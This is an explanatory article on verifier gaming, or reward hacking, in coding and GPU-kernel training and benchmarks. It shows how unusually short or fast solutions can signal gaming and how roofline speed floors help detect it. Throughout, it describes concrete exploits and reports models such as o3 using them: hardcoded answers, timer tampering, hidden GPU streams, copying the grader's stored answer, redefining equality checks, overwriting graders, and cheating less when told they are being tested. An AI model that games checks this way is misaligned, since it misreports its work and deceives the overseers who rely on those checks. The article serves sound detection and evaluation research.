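# Abnormally short, fast or cheap solutions as signs of verifier gaming

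## Why would a very cheap solution suggest that the verifier was gamed?

Verifier gaming, often called reward hacking, happens when an AI model passes an automatic check, the verifier, without doing the task that the check is meant to test. It is a problem mainly in training language models on mathematics and programming, where the verifier is often the only feedback a model gets, and in benchmarks that score models the same way. Gaming tends to save work, so one natural place to look for it is among cheap outliers, which are passing solutions that are far shorter, faster or less laborious than others for the same task. A cheap outlier may also be a clever, legitimate solution, which makes the sign hard to use.

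The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes a response to a problem, and a verifier, such as a test suite, a program that compares the final answer with a known one, or a timer, gives the response a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses a binary reward, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A graded reward can take more than two values. For example, it can be the fraction of tests that a program passes, or it can increase with the program's speed.

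Training with a binary reward pushes up the probability p that the verifier accepts a response. Moya and colleagues split this into p = p_G + p_H, where p_G is the probability of a correct response and p_H is the probability of a wrong response that the verifier accepts. The training objective depends only on the sum, so a model can earn more reward while solving fewer problems if p_H rises by more than p_G falls.

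Verifiers accept wrong answers largely because they check so little. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises used to train coding models, has about three tests per task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small model against those tests and then checked the rewarded programs against a larger suite of about 105 tests per task. An audit confirmed that roughly 48% of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger suite were wrong.

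### A sorting exercise

Suppose the task is to write a function that receives a list of numbers and returns them in ascending order. The model can read three tests, on the lists [3, 1, 2], [9, 4] and [7, 5, 0, 7]. An honest answer might take the numbers one at a time and slide each into its place:

```python
def sort_list(xs):
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        i = len(out)
        while i > 0 and out[i - 1] > x:
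            i -= 1
        out.insert(i, x)
    return out
```

Another answer stores the three results and looks them up:

```python
def sort_list(xs):
    answers = {(3, 1, 2): [1, 2, 3], (9, 4): [4, 9],
               (7, 5, 0, 7): [0, 5, 7, 7]}
    return answers[tuple(xs)]
```

This is hardcoding, which means returning stored answers to known test inputs instead of computing them. The function passes all three tests but crashes on any other list. Held-out tests, which the model could not read, would expose it. For optimisation tasks, the graders in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, generate the inputs at grading time and use different ones for the correctness and speed checks, so that a function cannot store its outputs during one check and replay them in the other.

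A third answer does nothing at all:

```python
def sort_list(xs):
    return []
```

A sorting function that always returns an empty list is a stub, meaning it has the right name and return type but does none of the work. A verifier that compares the output with the expected list will reject it, but one that only checks whether the output is in order will accept it, since an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a real case. A team at MIT Lincoln Labs gave a faulty sorting program to GenProg, a system that repairs code by simulated evolution, and wrote tests that measured whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time.

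### Four measures of cost

Code length is the size of the submitted program, in lines or characters. Runtime is how long the finished program takes to run on the test inputs. Tokens and tool calls measure the work done to produce the solution. Tokens are the word fragments in which a language model writes, and the token count includes the answer and any chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before it. Tool calls are the actions an agent takes along the way, such as running a command or opening a file.

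A gamed solution can be low on one of these measures and high on another. If the three test lists held 10,000 numbers each, the lookup program could still answer almost instantly, but its source would contain at least 30,000 stored numbers, far more text than any sorting routine. The model could generate that file with a short script, which would keep the token count small even though the code was very long. Runtime doesn't help with the original lists, because sorting three or four numbers takes so few comparisons that an ordinary timer can't distinguish it from a lookup.

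Runtime also has to be defined before it can be called low, because processor time and clock time can differ greatly. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment that capped each program's CPU usage, the time the processor spends computing. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used almost no processor time but had unlimited clock time.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a large example of the lookup trick. One task was to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. An agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and submitted the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines. The table was a little over a third of that length, but 2,900 lines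 would not look suspiciously short to anyone who hadn't seen the real compiler.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) includes a task that requires pulling certain identifiers out of a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls, but OpenAI's o3 model used two. It listed the task directory, found a file of precomputed answers that belonged to the grader, and copied them. The identifiers were correct. Because a run can be both correct and gamed, Thaman scores the two separately.

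### The inference and its two premises

The step from "cheap" to "probably gamed" rests on two premises. One is that gaming costs less than solving. The other is that honest solutions seldom cost that little. Bayes' rule shows what each contributes:

odds of gaming after the flag = odds before it × P(cheap | gamed) / P(cheap | honest)

A very cheap solution suggests gaming if gamed passes are often that cheap and honest passes rarely are. Suppose 40% of gamed passes and 2% of honest passes fall below some cost threshold. Falling below it then multiplies the odds of gaming by 40/2, or 20. If 50% of honest passes fall below it instead, the multiplier is 0.8, and a cheap solution is slightly less suspect than an average one.

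There is decent evidence that models game more when gaming takes less work than solving the task honestly. Thaman made tasks harder to solve honestly but left the loopholes unchanged. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones, and all 13 models gamed more often on the hard tasks. The rate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and that for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from zero to 1.8%, an increase too small to mean much alone. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) used word games and puzzles with planted loopholes, and varied the difficulty of both the puzzles and the loopholes. Most models cheated more when the puzzle was harder, and models cheated less when the loophole was harder to exploit (at the hardest setting, the solution file was encrypted and the key was in another folder). In *BAITBENCH*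 (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, gaming became rarer as the datasets grew, which fits the same pattern if more data makes the tasks easier to solve honestly.

These experiments examine when models game the verifier, but they do not establish that every gamed run is cheap, which must be true for the first premise to hold.

The second premise is a judgement about the task, which people usually make from experience. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design a controller for braking aircraft on a carrier deck. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect controllers almost at once. Because the problem had seemed hard, this eventually raised suspicions about the physics simulator. Some controllers applied a force so large that it overflowed the variable meant to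 hold it and rolled over to zero, so the simulator scored a catastrophic landing as a gentle one. The warning sign here was the small amount of search, a measure similar to token count, and it was informative because Feldt had a fair idea of how much work the problem should take.

### How each premise can fail

The sorting exercise provides a counterexample to the second premise. Python has a built-in sorting function, so the body of the solution can be `return sorted(xs)`, which is one line, like the stub, and correct on every list. Unless the exercise forbids library functions, the shortest program is also the best one. Lehman and colleagues devote a category of their anecdotes to evolved solutions that went beyond what the experimenters had thought possible. How often flagged solutions are legitimate like these is an empirical question.

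The first premise also fails because finding a loophole can take effort. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, asked models to infer a general rule from examples, such as that trains with a red car go east. Some models instead listed the direction of each train, which satisfied a verifier that checked only the directions. GPT-5-mini produced no such answers at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models gamed the verifier because they thought too little. Effort was set for the whole model rather than for each answer, so these counts do not prove that a gamed answer used more tokens than an honest answer to the same problem, but they make it hard to believe that gaming and low token counts generally go together.

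*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the first premise but warns that a model can hide a shortcut behind a long, plausible chain of thought, so it treats the length of the reasoning as an unreliable measure of effort. The opposite also happened in the paper's experiments, where one small model, trained with a verifier that accepted any program containing the word "else", stopped writing a chain of thought altogether.

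In longer tasks, the gaming may come late. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) studied 456 human-labelled agent runs and found that exploits typically appeared mid-run, after legitimate work. The token and tool-call totals for such a run include that earlier work, so they need not be low.

Some wrong programs pass by luck. Zhang's leaky tests rewarded many of these, which look like honest attempts with a bug. They count as verifier gaming in the broad sense, since they pass without doing the task, but they take no shortcut, so there is no reason to expect them to be short or quick.

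### Cheap compared with what?

A solution's length or number of tool calls is only low relative to other solutions of the same task. The reference solutions in SpecBench run from about 1,500 lines for a parser of JSON, a common data format, to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. A single cut-off across the benchmark could flag every JSON parser and still miss a kernel with nine tenths of its code missing. In Thaman's tasks, an honest solution typically takes 12 tool calls on the standard version and about twice as many on the hard one.

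RLVR often produces a comparison group without extra work. Zhang's training algorithm sampled eight attempts at each task, so a passing program could be compared with up to seven others written for the same problem under the same conditions. But eight is a small sample, and some of the other attempts may also game the verifier. If six of the eight hardcode the answers, hardcoding sets the normal length, and a program that actually solves the task looks abnormally long. The comparison then needs a reference from outside the group, such as a human solution or a calculated minimum for the resources a real solution requires.

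This matters most when the reward is binary, because all passing solutions then get the same score. Zheng and colleagues describe two accepted runs on a task to work out which records in a dataset belong together. One agent built a matching program from the data it had, while the other found the hidden answers online and copied them, and both scored 1.00. With a graded reward, the score itself may look strange. In the compiler run, the visible pass rate was 53% for the real compiler and 97% for the table, a jump that might prompt someone to investigate. When the reward is speed, an abnormal runtime is an abnormal score, and some of the best-known cases involve manipulated timing. But a graded reward doesn't prevent gaming. The search procedure in the compiler run kept the table because it scored higher.

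Researchers fall back on signs such as unusually cheap solutions because the true reward for an individual response is usually unavailable, as *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) points out. Moya and colleagues prove a stronger result, that no monitor using only the record of RLVR training can distinguish a case in which some accepted responses are wrong from one in which all of them are right. This record includes the problems, the responses, the verdicts and even the model's internal parameters. Token counts and code lengths can be computed from it, so the proof also covers a flag on short solutions. Such a flag works only with the outside assumption that honest solutions to the particular task are not that short. Moya and colleagues bring in outside information more directly, by auditing some of the accepted responses for correctness.

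## What do impossibly fast solutions turn out to be doing?

Most of the documented cases of impossibly fast solutions involve kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU) and carry out one operation each, such as a matrix multiplication. A grader for kernels works roughly like this:

```python
expected = reference(x)
synchronize()                 # wait for the GPU to finish
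start = clock()
result = candidate(x)
synchronize()
elapsed = clock() - start
passed = all_close(result, expected)
speedup = reference_time / elapsed
```

Here `reference` is a program known to be correct and `candidate` is the one the model wrote. The check allows small differences in the results because two correct programs can round differently. The calls to `synchronize` make the main processor wait for the GPU; otherwise it hands over work and moves on. Without the second call, the clock would stop as soon as the candidate had queued its work, possibly long before the GPU finished it.

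Instead of computing the result faster, a gamed candidate can reduce `elapsed` by altering the clock, doing the work outside the timed lines, returning an answer that already exists, or altering the comparison so that no work is necessary. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) sorts similar exploits into concurrency tricks, stored results and tampering with the environment. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips, covers much the same tricks, so they are not limited to NVIDIA's GPUs.

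### Altering the clock

A Python program can replace a library's functions while it runs, so a candidate solution that runs in the same process as the grader can replace the grader's timing functions. Agents did this in 3.3% of the submissions to *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), an NVIDIA kernel benchmark, and the replacements reported falsely low runtimes.

Disabling synchronisation has a similar effect. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel for prefix sums, the running totals of a list. The program o3 submitted switched off synchronisation as soon as the grader loaded it. The grader's calls to wait for the GPU then did nothing, so the grader could no longer measure the real execution time.

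An altered timer can show any runtime, including a believable one. The reported cases stand out because the models set, or ended up with, absurdly low figures. A replaced timer that subtracted 20% from the true runtime would produce no outlier. RealisticTritonBench avoids the problem by running its timer and its accuracy check in separate processes that the kernel cannot reach.

### Working outside the timed region

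The best-documented timing gap comes from KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. Each task gives a model a working program in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, to speed up. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on these tasks with speed as the reward.

A GPU takes its work from queues called streams, and it can process several at once. KernelBench's timer measured the interval between a start marker and an end marker in the main stream. The model learned to open extra streams and put the computation there, so the main stream reached its end marker almost at once while the real work carried on in the others. The grader waited for all the streams only after it had recorded the end time. The results were complete by the time the grader checked them, so only the speed looked wrong.

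Of the 250 kernels, 82 (32.8%) exploited this gap, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. If that figure is a mean and the other 168 kernels averaged about 3-fold, the 82 must have averaged nearly 50-fold. Li and colleagues concluded that instructions in the prompt were not enough to stop this, so they changed the timer to record the end time only after all streams had finished. After this and other fixes, the mean speedup in their final results was 3.12-fold and the median was 1.42-fold.

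GitHub users found another gap in the same project. A program could return an object that looked like a tensor, the array of numbers the grader expected, but only stored the inputs. The object put off the multiplication until something read its contents, which first happened during the correctness check, after the timer had stopped. Li and colleagues responded by testing the output before the timer stops. The tests check, among other things, whether the output is an ordinary tensor and whether it occupies any memory. The published code for the ordinary-tensor test checks only the name of the output's type, so a disguised object whose type was also called "Tensor" would pass.

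They also re-timed suspicious results on a second GPU. Any speedup above 3x, or more than double the previous best, had to come within 10% of its original value. This catches random timing errors, but it would not catch the stream trick, which produces the same false time on every GPU. They relied on a second model to detect gaming by reading the code whenever the reward jumped.

Both gaps exist because the grader times only one small piece of a program. RealisticTritonBench puts the kernel inside a working system that serves a language model and times how quickly that system produces text. Work hidden on another stream then either adds to the measured time or finishes too late and corrupts the output.

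Models released in 2026 used the same idea. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a task to speed up the training of a language model. Claude found a function that the grader called outside the timed region and moved all the relevant computation into it, so the timed call only had to look up the result. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported something similar from Claude Fable 5.2. The task was to speed up a routine in a Python library for working with graphs, and peralice had raised the target to make it hard to reach honestly. Fable did an unusual amount of work outside the metered function and tailored its code to the test set.

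Doing work outside the timer is gaming when the timer was supposed to measure that work. Many legitimate programs also do some work before the clock starts, in a setup stage where they compile code or rearrange data that they will use many times. You can't tell these cases apart from the elapsed time.

### Returning an answer that already exists

In the prefix-sum task, o3's program switched off synchronisation and also copied the grader's answer. The grader had already computed the correct answer and stored it in a variable. When the grader called the program, the program searched back through the call stack, the chain of functions currently running, until it found that variable, and returned its contents. According to the model's comment in the code, this needed "no GPU work". The program also contained a real kernel to use when it could not find a stored answer, so it might have looked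 like a correct, ordinary program if tested outside the grader.

A kernel can also pick up the reference answer without searching for it. When a program allocates GPU memory without clearing it, the memory may still hold whatever the last program left there. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes kernels that allocate an output array this way just after the reference program has run. The array may already hold the correct values, so the kernel can pass without writing all of its output.

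Other programs reuse their own earlier results. The CUDA-L1 model wrote kernels that cached each result by the input's memory address and returned it the next time an input had that address. A new input at an old address should produce a wrong answer and fail the correctness check, but the check tolerated small errors, and a few of these kernels passed.

On a larger scale, a model can copy the result of a whole training run. One task in RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further on new data) while producing essentially the same model. The score is the logarithm of the running time in seconds. A solution is valid if its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, differ from the reference weights by less than 5.3 in total.

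The model has access to the reference weights, so a script can copy them and skip the training. The copy passes the validity test with a difference of exactly zero. An exact match is a clue that the training was skipped, because a legitimate speedup often changes the order of some calculations and leaves small rounding differences.

In METR's tests, o3 eventually gamed this task in every run. METR then added one of four instructions to the prompt, ran each version 20 times, and checked whether o3's first response contained a plan to game the task. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still planned to game it in 14 of 20 responses. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, at least for the prefix-sum program, because when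 METR asked o3 whether its plan matched what the user wanted, it answered "no" all ten times.

A later replication of the fine-tuning result at first found the same thing. An LLM judge, a language model asked to assess each run, marked all ten of o3's runs as gamed. Adding a sentence that said the model could not simply copy the reference weights changed nothing, and neither did thoroughly rewriting the instructions. A warning that any cheating would lead to disqualification cut the number to three in ten. Chance does not easily explain a drop that large, but it came after several failed attempts at a better prompt, and the judge's accuracy had been checked only lightly. When a further version presented the task as a casual request from a colleague, o3 went back to gaming it.

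Copying doesn't always produce a fast program. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained models to write GPU kernels and gave each correct kernel a score of

score = 0.3 + (reference time / kernel time)

and each incorrect one zero. In early experiments a small model often called the reference program instead of writing a kernel. It copied the code outright, or wrapped it in error-handling code, or inherited it through Python's class system. A copy runs at the speed of the original, so it earns about 1.3. This is hardly an outlier, but it beats zero, and the model was too weak to write many correct kernels. The training algorithm compares each attempt with others at the same task, so when only the copies pass, it reinforces them strongly.

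Baronio and colleagues switched to a more capable model and gave a score of zero to any response that used PyTorch's ready-made operations. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes the same kind of copying in a much stronger model, and ways to disguise it, such as adding a custom kernel that only copies the finished result from one place to another. A search for unusually fast solutions would miss both the copying and its disguises.

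### Altering the comparison

The grader's last step compares the candidate's result with the expected one. In another of METR's examples, o3 returned a special kind of tensor that defined its own equality test, so this comparison always succeeded. The tensor had the right shape and data type, which got it through the preliminary checks, but it stored only a single number. By o3's estimate, the program would run in about 0 milliseconds.

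A program that redefines equality can return nothing useful and still pass, so an independent check of its output would expose it immediately. By contrast, a program that returns the reference answer, or a kernel that hides its work on another stream, still produces correct output.

o3 went a step further on a task that scored solutions to programming contest problems. It replaced the grader's evaluation function with one that reported success every time, and then submitted a minimal program for each problem. Speed was not the goal there, so the saving would show up in the length of the code.

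A model can also get a faster time by running a smaller problem than the reference does. KernelBench tasks come with fixed sizes, such as the number of inputs to process in one batch, and some of the CUDA-L1 kernels reduced them. The times were accurate, but their ratio no longer measured a speedup because the kernel did less work than the reference.

### When the reference is the slow part

A speedup can also be huge because the reference does far more work than the task needs. The Japanese company Sakana AI ran into this problem with its AI CUDA Engineer, a 2025 system that used language models to write and improve kernels for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs. Its public archive holds about 30,000 kernels for KernelBench tasks. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own kernels with kernels from this archive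 on 59 problems. For each problem, the paper reviewed the archive's correct kernels from fastest to slowest and used the first that was not gamed and did not merely call PyTorch.

In Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an improved system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x. The average fell to 1.49x when they removed the tasks they considered contaminated. Some of the kernels that exploited these tasks had apparent speedups of 50x to 120x.

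Lange and colleagues removed a task if its outputs all lay between -0.01 and 0.01, where a wrong answer can pass as a rounding error. They also removed tasks whose outputs hardly changed with the input or were almost uniform, and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find tasks with a wasteful reference program. Close to 90 of the 200 tasks failed at least one of these tests, in most cases because the reference program was wasteful.

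One of the removed tasks multiplies a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The reference fills in all the zeros and performs a full matrix multiplication. For a diagonal matrix with N rows and a second matrix with M columns, that takes about N²M multiplications. But multiplying by a diagonal matrix only scales each row of the other matrix by one number, so NM multiplications are enough. Sakana's system found this shortcut, and its code ran 51 times faster than the reference.

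Lange and colleagues present this kernel as an example of cheating, while Li and colleagues present the same shortcut, with a speedup of 64, as one of their model's successes. Li and colleagues have the better case about the kernel itself, because it computes the right product for every input and a human engineer would use the same shortcut. Lange and colleagues are right that the speedup is misleading, since it mostly measures how wasteful the reference was. Averaging it with ordinary results makes a system look better at writing kernels than it is. The CUDA-L1 average speedup of 3.12 covers all 250 tasks, including this one, and the much lower median suggests that a minority of very large speedups raises the average.

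In the other worked example, the task applies a long chain of operations to a block of data. Near the end, a softmax rescales each group of numbers so that they add up to 1. By that point each group contains only one number, so the softmax always gives 1, and nothing earlier in the chain can affect the final answer. Sakana's system wrote that constant into its kernel, which ran 124 times faster than the reference. The code still contains the loops for the earlier operations, but nothing uses their result, so a compiler can delete them. A reader skimming the source would see well over a hundred lines that appear to do the whole job.

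This kernel is also correct, in the sense that the task as written has a constant answer. Whoever set the task presumably didn't realise this, and nobody wanted a program that prints a constant, so it seems fairest to call the task broken. In both examples, the speed was a good reason to look at the code, and doing so revealed a fault in the benchmark.

Sakana's replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several starting conditions and input sizes, which makes it harder for a kernel to pass by returning stored answers or relying on narrow assumptions. It measures runtime in more than one way and draws its tasks from realistic uses, such as parts of an image classifier and of Meta's Llama language model. It also covers the backward pass, the stage of training that works out how to adjust the weights, which KernelBench leaves out. The best forward-pass speedups on these tasks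 were about 2.5x, but some of the simpler kernels lost part of their advantage on input sizes they had not been optimised for.

Improving a benchmark reduces gaming but doesn't end it. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) added hidden tests and made the comparison fairer by giving the reference programs a faster number format. An audit with two LLM judges still confirmed six gamed kernels.

### How often models do this

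METR found gaming in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and at more than 43 times that rate, or about 30%, on RE-Bench. These figures come from an early version of o3, but METR saw similar results with the released one. The model could see the whole scoring function on the RE-Bench tasks, which METR thinks may have both suggested bypassing it and made that easier. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and the software that let the model act was different. METR checked some of them more thoroughly by reading every run, so part of the gap may come from better detection. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people it paid to attempt its tasks, who earned more for better scores.

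The difference affects how to interpret a fast solution. The flag in the earlier example multiplies the odds of gaming by 20, so a flagged solution has about a 12% chance of being gamed if 0.7% of passing solutions are gamed, and about a 90% chance if 30% are.

Figures for models newer than o3 don't form a simple trend. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It gave no percentage but reported how the cheating affected its main measurement, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the affected runs gave 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code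 that described the expected answer.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

Other tests give much lower figures for the latest models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the tracker's results for some other models. Another benchmark, run by peralice, consists largely of honeypots, tasks designed to offer a tempting shortcut.

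| Model | Test | Runs with gaming | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Ordinary work | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Ordinary work | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Mostly honeypots | about 10% | peralice |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Ordinary work | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Mostly honeypots | about 30% | peralice |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Ordinary work | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
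| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Ordinary work | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | Ordinary work | 50.9% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary work | 62.8% | InternetUA |

Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of about 4% on one test and 30% on the other, so a single rate for a model means little unless the tasks are also given. The tests also differ in what they count. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case of what Gray Swan counts, in which an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is bad behaviour, but it has little to do with a verifier. None of the figures in the table is a rate for faked runtimes.

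A low cheating rate may also reflect a model's awareness that it is being tested. On one honeypot, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But on the graph-library task, which was not built as a honeypot, Fable 5.2 cheated by moving work outside the timer.

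## How fast is too fast?

A kernel may run 50 times faster than its reference because the reference is slow. A better test compares the measured time with a calculated minimum that no legitimate solution of the stated task can beat, which GPU engineers often call the speed-of-light bound. If that minimum is right, a time below it means that the timer was wrong or that the kernel didn't do all its work while it was being timed.

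### The roofline bound

Most floors for GPU code come from the roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009. A kernel has to do arithmetic, and it has to move data between the GPU's main memory and its processors. The hardware has a maximum rate for each. If a task needs F arithmetic operations and moves B bytes, on a GPU with a peak rate of P operations per second and a memory bandwidth of W bytes per second, then

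time ≥ max(F / P, B / W)

The formula takes the larger term because a GPU can fetch the next block of data while it works on the current one. At best, the shorter job finishes within the longer one. The sum of the two terms wouldn't be a floor, because a well-written kernel could run faster than that.

The byte count also has to be a minimum, so it includes each input and output value only once. Real kernels often fetch the same value several times because the chip's fast memory is too small to hold everything.

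### Multiplying two matrices

*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to the KernelBench tasks, works through the example of multiplying two 4096 by 4096 matrices on an NVIDIA H100. The matrix entries are in BF16, which uses two bytes per number.

Each entry of the result is a sum of 4096 products, which takes 4096 multiplications and about as many additions. There are 4096² entries, so the total is 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion operations. The H100's data sheet gives a peak of about 990 trillion BF16 operations per second on its tensor cores, the units built for matrix multiplication. The arithmetic therefore takes at least 0.138 milliseconds (ms).

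The kernel must also read two matrices and write one, which means moving 3 × 4096² numbers at two bytes each, or about 100 million bytes. At 3.35 trillion bytes per second, this takes about 0.03 ms. The floor is the larger of the two times, 0.138 ms, so the guideline is that something is wrong with any kernel with a reported time below that.

Which of the two terms is larger depends on the size of the matrices. Multiplying two N by N matrices in BF16 takes 2N³ operations and moves 6N² bytes, which is N/3 operations per byte. The H100 can do about 296 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so arithmetic sets the minimum time when N is above about 890, and memory sets it below that.

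For simpler operations, such as ReLU, which replaces the negative numbers in an array with zero, the time needed to move data through memory sets the minimum runtime at any array size. *KernelBench-Verified* describes a ReLU kernel by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a reported speedup of 374x. The kernel checked whether the array had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged, which gave the right answer because the test inputs contained no negative numbers. A kernel that actually computes ReLU has to read the whole array and write another of the same size. PyTorch's own version does little else, so a real 374-fold speedup would be possible only if more than 99% of PyTorch's running time were unnecessary. That is hard to believe for a large array, even without calculating the exact minimum.

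A short runtime is a weaker sign of gaming when the array is small. Launching a kernel takes a few microseconds (µs) whatever the kernel does, and the ReLU task in the original KernelBench took only 13 µs. When fixed overhead makes up much of the measured time, legitimate and gamed kernels can both take well over the minimum time the computation needs. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged its simpler tasks to take between 1 and 15 ms so that speedups would be more meaningful, and the ReLU task now takes about 7 ms. The change also makes skipped work easier to detect.

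### Times just above the floor

The lab also advises looking more closely at kernels that come very near the 0.138 ms limit. The calculation assumes that the tensor cores are never idle, that each number crosses from main memory only once, and that launching the kernel and moving data within the chip take no time. Most well-optimised kernels fall short of this ideal.

NVIDIA's *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* reports that the fastest legitimate kernels its agents found for 59 KernelBench tasks took nearly twice the minimum time on average. They were on average 3.91 times as fast as PyTorch, while kernels running in the minimum time would have been 7.46 times as fast.

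But some came much closer. The same paper replayed its records to test a rule that would have stopped the agents' work on a task once a kernel beat PyTorch and came within 25% of the floor. The rule would have saved 15% of GPT-5.2's tokens, so a fair number of legitimate kernels must have got that close. Kernel engineers also try to get close to the floor, so a time just above it is a reason to read the code, but much weaker evidence of gaming than a time below it.

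### Calculating floors automatically

*SOL-ExecBench* has 235 tasks, most of them with about 16 different input sizes, so NVIDIA needed thousands of floors. It built a tool called SOLAR to derive them from the reference programs.

SOLAR runs the reference program and records its operations and the shapes of the arrays passed between them. It rewrites each operation as a formula over the arrays' dimensions. Matrix multiplication, for example, becomes "MK, KN → MN", and the product of M, K and N is the number of multiply-and-add steps. The same formula gives the sizes of the inputs and outputs, which determine how many bytes must be moved. SOLAR adds up the steps and bytes and applies the roofline bound. For unfamiliar operations, a language model writes the conversion, and SOLAR checks that the converted version gives the same output as the original.

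*SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version in which a language model translates the whole program into simple loops. SOLAR runs the translation and compares its output with the original's, and ordinary code does the counting. Leaving the counting to code makes sense because language models are unreliable at estimating floors directly. When Huang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the floors for 270 KernelBench tasks, it got 83% right overall but only 38% on the 50 tasks that involve larger pieces of a neural network. Of its 46 errors, 20 were off by more than a factor of ten.

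One of their examples shows how a floor can be too high even when all the counts are right. A small program multiplies an array by a matrix, adds a constant to each column, and multiplies the result by another matrix. This takes 83.9 million operations. If each multiplication runs as a separate kernel, the first must write its result to main memory and the second must read it back. The program then moves 2.03 megabytes, and the minimum time on one version of the H100 is 1.00 µs. A single fused kernel can keep the intermediate result on the chip, which cuts the traffic to 0.99 megabytes and the minimum to 0.82 µs.

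SOLAR reports both figures as bounds. The first can help an engineer see what fusing would save, but only the second is safe for detecting gaming, because a legitimate fused kernel could run in 0.9 µs, which is below the first bound.

SOLAR can also raise the floor by accounting for the chip's limited memory, which forces large tasks to fetch some data repeatedly. On KernelBench's single-operation tasks, PyTorch takes 4.3 times as long as the simpler fused floor and 1.9 times as long as this higher one. A higher floor catches more gaming if SOLAR models the chip's memory accurately.

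### The SOL score

*SOL-ExecBench* uses the floor to score kernels as well as to check them:

score = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

T_k is the kernel's time, T_SOL is the floor, and T_b is the time of an optimised baseline program that NVIDIA keeps private. Suppose the floor is 50 µs and the baseline takes 100 µs. A kernel that takes 75 µs scores 50 / (25 + 50), or 0.67. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the floor scores 1.

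A kernel that reported 40 µs would score 50 / (−10 + 50), or 1.25, which should be impossible. The benchmark treats any time below the floor as a reason to check whether the kernel is gaming the test and whether SOLAR got the floor wrong. The same rule applies when the baseline beats the floor.

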